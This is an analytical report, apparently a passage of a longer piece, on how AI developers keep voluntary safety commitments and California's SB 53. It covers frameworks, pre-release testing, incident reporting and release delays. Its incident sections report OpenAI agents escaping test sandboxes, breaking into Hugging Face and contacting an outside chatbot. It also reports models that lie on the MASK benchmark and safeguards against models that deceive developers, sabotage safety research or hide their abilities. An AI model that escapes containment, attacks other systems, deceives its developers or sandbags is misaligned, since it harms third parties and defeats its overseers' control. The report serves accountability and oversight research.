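The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher. This could be because companies that already took safety seriously were the first to sign. Membership may also have raised scores directly, because some indicators cover sharing information with other companies and taking part in a forum for doing so.

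Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over 50 percent. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights but kept its precautions secret so as not to help thieves, and some of the signatories mostly don't develop models.

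Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have kept the others without publishing any evidence. They scored disclosure because it lets outsiders hold companies to their public promises.

The scores are also weak evidence that the commitments changed anything. The researchers looked for actions taken since the start of 2023, but the first companies signed in July, so a company could earn points for something it was already doing. The study also has no comparison group of companies that did not sign.

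The commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company that never built one could also have kept several of its promises by doing nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments specify what evidence would show that a promise was kept, and that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did to keep each one.

### Publishing a framework

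Publishing a safety framework is much less of a burden on a developer than delaying a model, yet not every company that promised a framework has published one. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments, promising to publish theirs by February 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai had not published a framework, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

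The institute's AI Safety Index grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected public documents and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five returned. The seven reviewers then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

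| Developer | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | B− | C+ |
| **OpenAI** | C+ | C+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C+ |
| **Meta** | C− | D+ |
| **xAI** | D | D− |
| **Z.ai** | D− | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D− | F |
| **DeepSeek** | F | F |
| **Mistral** | F | F |

The first column covers how well a company identifies, analyses and handles risks, and who inside the company is responsible. The second covers the company's own tests for dangerous capabilities and what it lets outsiders test or review. For risk assessment, the institute told reviewers to look at tests companies had carried out, not at what they had promised.

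The Future of Life Institute wants much stricter limits on AI. Its 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and its October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Two of the index's 37 indicators are whether a company endorsed the 2025 statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. They belong to a different area from the grades in the table but affect the overall grades. Another panel of reviewers might have graded the same evidence more generously, particularly since the grades measure companies against an absolute standard.

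The institute's more specific findings depend less on its general stance. It found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. For example, OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. A company with such a framework can comply fully and still release whatever its leaders want.

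California's SB 53 holds a large developer only to the framework it publishes under the law. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new framework defines levels of risk but does not tie them to binding precautions. The more detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic weakened in February 2026.

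Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter rules and tracks whether AI companies break their safety policies. She sees the two documents as an effort to minimize legal duties. A more charitable reading is that a company can aim higher in a voluntary document if a court will not punish it for falling short. On either reading, Anthropic could comply with SB 53 without doing everything that its better-known policy describes.

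### Testing before release

Developers usually test their models before release, so disputes tend to be about whether they tested the right version and whether the test measured the right thing.

In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, calls for an evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

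When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that further safety evaluations by Google had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model.

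If she is right, Google's first answer was wrong, and users had an unannounced model for seven days. But Google may have done the further evaluations before launch without publishing them, so the evidence does not show that it skipped a test. Outsiders could settle such questions if developers had to publish the date of each test and the exact version tested.

Testing also becomes less reliable when a bad result would harm the developer's business. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold would have required Anthropic to slow down while its competitors continued. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

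Such pressure can affect a test even if nobody falsifies a result. Staff still choose how many attempts the model gets and judge ambiguous successes. If each choice is defensible but they all favor a lower score, the model can end up below the threshold, and the test loses much of its value even though the developer ran it honestly. OpenAI once leaned the other way and treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity as a precaution.

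### Reporting incidents and admitting outsiders

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months.

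The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first prominent test of this reporting duty, and OpenAI did not have to report it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

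OpenAI could therefore have complied with the reporting rule without telling the state that its agents had broken into another company. But it disclosed the attack publicly, some days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for this kind of incident during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

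Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this difficulty in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

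Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about the law in *Trust but Verify*, a report published in November for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe SB 53 as an attempt to produce evidence for later policies. The law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and has government bodies help check their claims. The report explains how to carry out the law but doesn't assess which companies have obeyed it.

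The two views can be reconciled, because a government can have the power to check a claim without having the staff, information or routine to do so. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to build its capacity for evaluations and make sure it learns of serious incidents. They also say the state still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports to examine first. Several people involved in the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in these decisions, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state emergency office that receives the incident reports.

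Outside investigators can fill some of this gap if a developer gives them access. METR and Redwood Research worked out how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore learned much more about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI had followed its own rules.

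SB 53 does not require developers to admit outside auditors. An earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener believes the earlier bill would also have covered the Hugging Face attack.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws to sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

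California also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures are right, OpenAI made at most about a third of the incidents public. It may have had no duty to disclose the rest, and not all of them were successful attacks. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI responded that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

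Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by OpenAI's foundation and one by its company, the total would be $400,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. He also wants an injunction, which might matter more than the money because it could change how OpenAI tests its models.

### Delaying or changing a release

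A framework can burden a developer most when it requires holding back a model, and the clearest alleged departures concern this requirement. In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually specific commitment not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on the benchmark.

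xAI explained that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. A coding model may have fewer chances to mislead people in conversation. But Gallagher argues that losing control of a model is a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. An exception for coding would also have been more convincing if xAI had written it into the framework before it had a model that needed one.

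xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which came in just under the limit, with a lying rate of 49 percent. The limit may have had an effect, if engineers kept working on the model until it passed. The score could also be a coincidence, and a model that lies 49 percent of the time is hardly more honest than one that lies 51 percent of the time.

The dispute over whether OpenAI followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 is about the framework's wording. OpenAI treated the model as its first with "high" capability in cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for such models, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these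 safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it can also work on its own for long periods, and that this one could not. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it issued with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. (Encode's founder was one of the seven reviewers for the AI Safety Index.)

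Even on OpenAI's reading, the release depended on an assessment of long-range autonomy, which the company said it had no definitive way to make. OpenAI said it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world in completing tasks on its own. A cautious developer could have applied the safeguards until it had a better test, or changed the framework before releasing the model.

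The case might have become the first test of SB 53. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A judge would have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant, and a company could benefit from having written an unclear rule.

Developers have also held models back, as Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out in November, but a company can be more willing to announce a delay than to admit that a release broke its rules. The known cases therefore don't show how often developers comply, since ten reported delays could follow ten bad test results or fifty.

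A problem can also continue after a developer's systems detect it. The California complaint also alleges, according to IBTimes UK, that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until staff intervened. OpenAI had strengthened its security weeks earlier.

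Compliance is uneven, but firms generally comply more with the duties that burden them less. Most of the leading American developers have published frameworks and run tests. They give outsiders access on terms the developers largely choose, and they have often revised or reinterpreted promises that would delay a product. There are too few documented cases to calculate a compliance rate for any of these duties. Critics also look hardest at the companies that publish most, and they cannot accuse a developer of breaking its framework if it doesn't have one.

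### Measuring the effect of a supplied test

No published study appears to isolate the effect of a safety test that a leading developer supplied to others. Such a study would have to compare what developers released after receiving the test with what similar developers released without it.

The most convincing study would use a lottery. Suppose a supplier has a new test, and 20 developers want it. An independent body gives it to ten of them, chosen at random, in the first year and to the other ten in the second. Evaluators then use a separate method, kept secret from all 20, to measure how dangerous each developer's models are at release. Because the order was random, any large difference between the groups in the first year would probably come from the test.

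Twenty developers may be too few to show whether a safety test leads developers to delay dangerous models. Suppose ten developers have the test and ten don't, and each builds one dangerous model in the first year. If five developers with the test delay their models and two without it do, a difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 17 percent of the time even if the test had no effect. With 50 developers in each group and the same proportions, the probability would be well under 1 percent. There are not 100 leading developers, so researchers would have to combine results from several tests or follow the same developers over many releases.

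Withholding a test for dangerous capabilities also raises an ethical problem. A supplier could justify it more easily if it could not support every developer at once, since some would have to wait anyway.

Researchers could estimate the effect of a limit without a lottery by comparing models that score just above and just below it. Models that score 29 and 31 percent are about equally dangerous, but a standard with a 30 percent limit requires developers to delay only the second. If developers delay 70 percent of the models just above the limit and 20 percent of those just below it, the limit probably causes most of the difference. This comparison would not measure the effect of the free test, and it would need scores for every model, including those that developers never released.

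Developers can undermine this comparison by adjusting a model or a test until the score falls just below the limit. An unusual number of scores at 28 and 29 percent, with very few at 31, would be a warning sign. It would suggest that the standard had affected developers' behavior, but researchers would need a second test to find out whether developers had made their models safer or only found a way to pass the first test.
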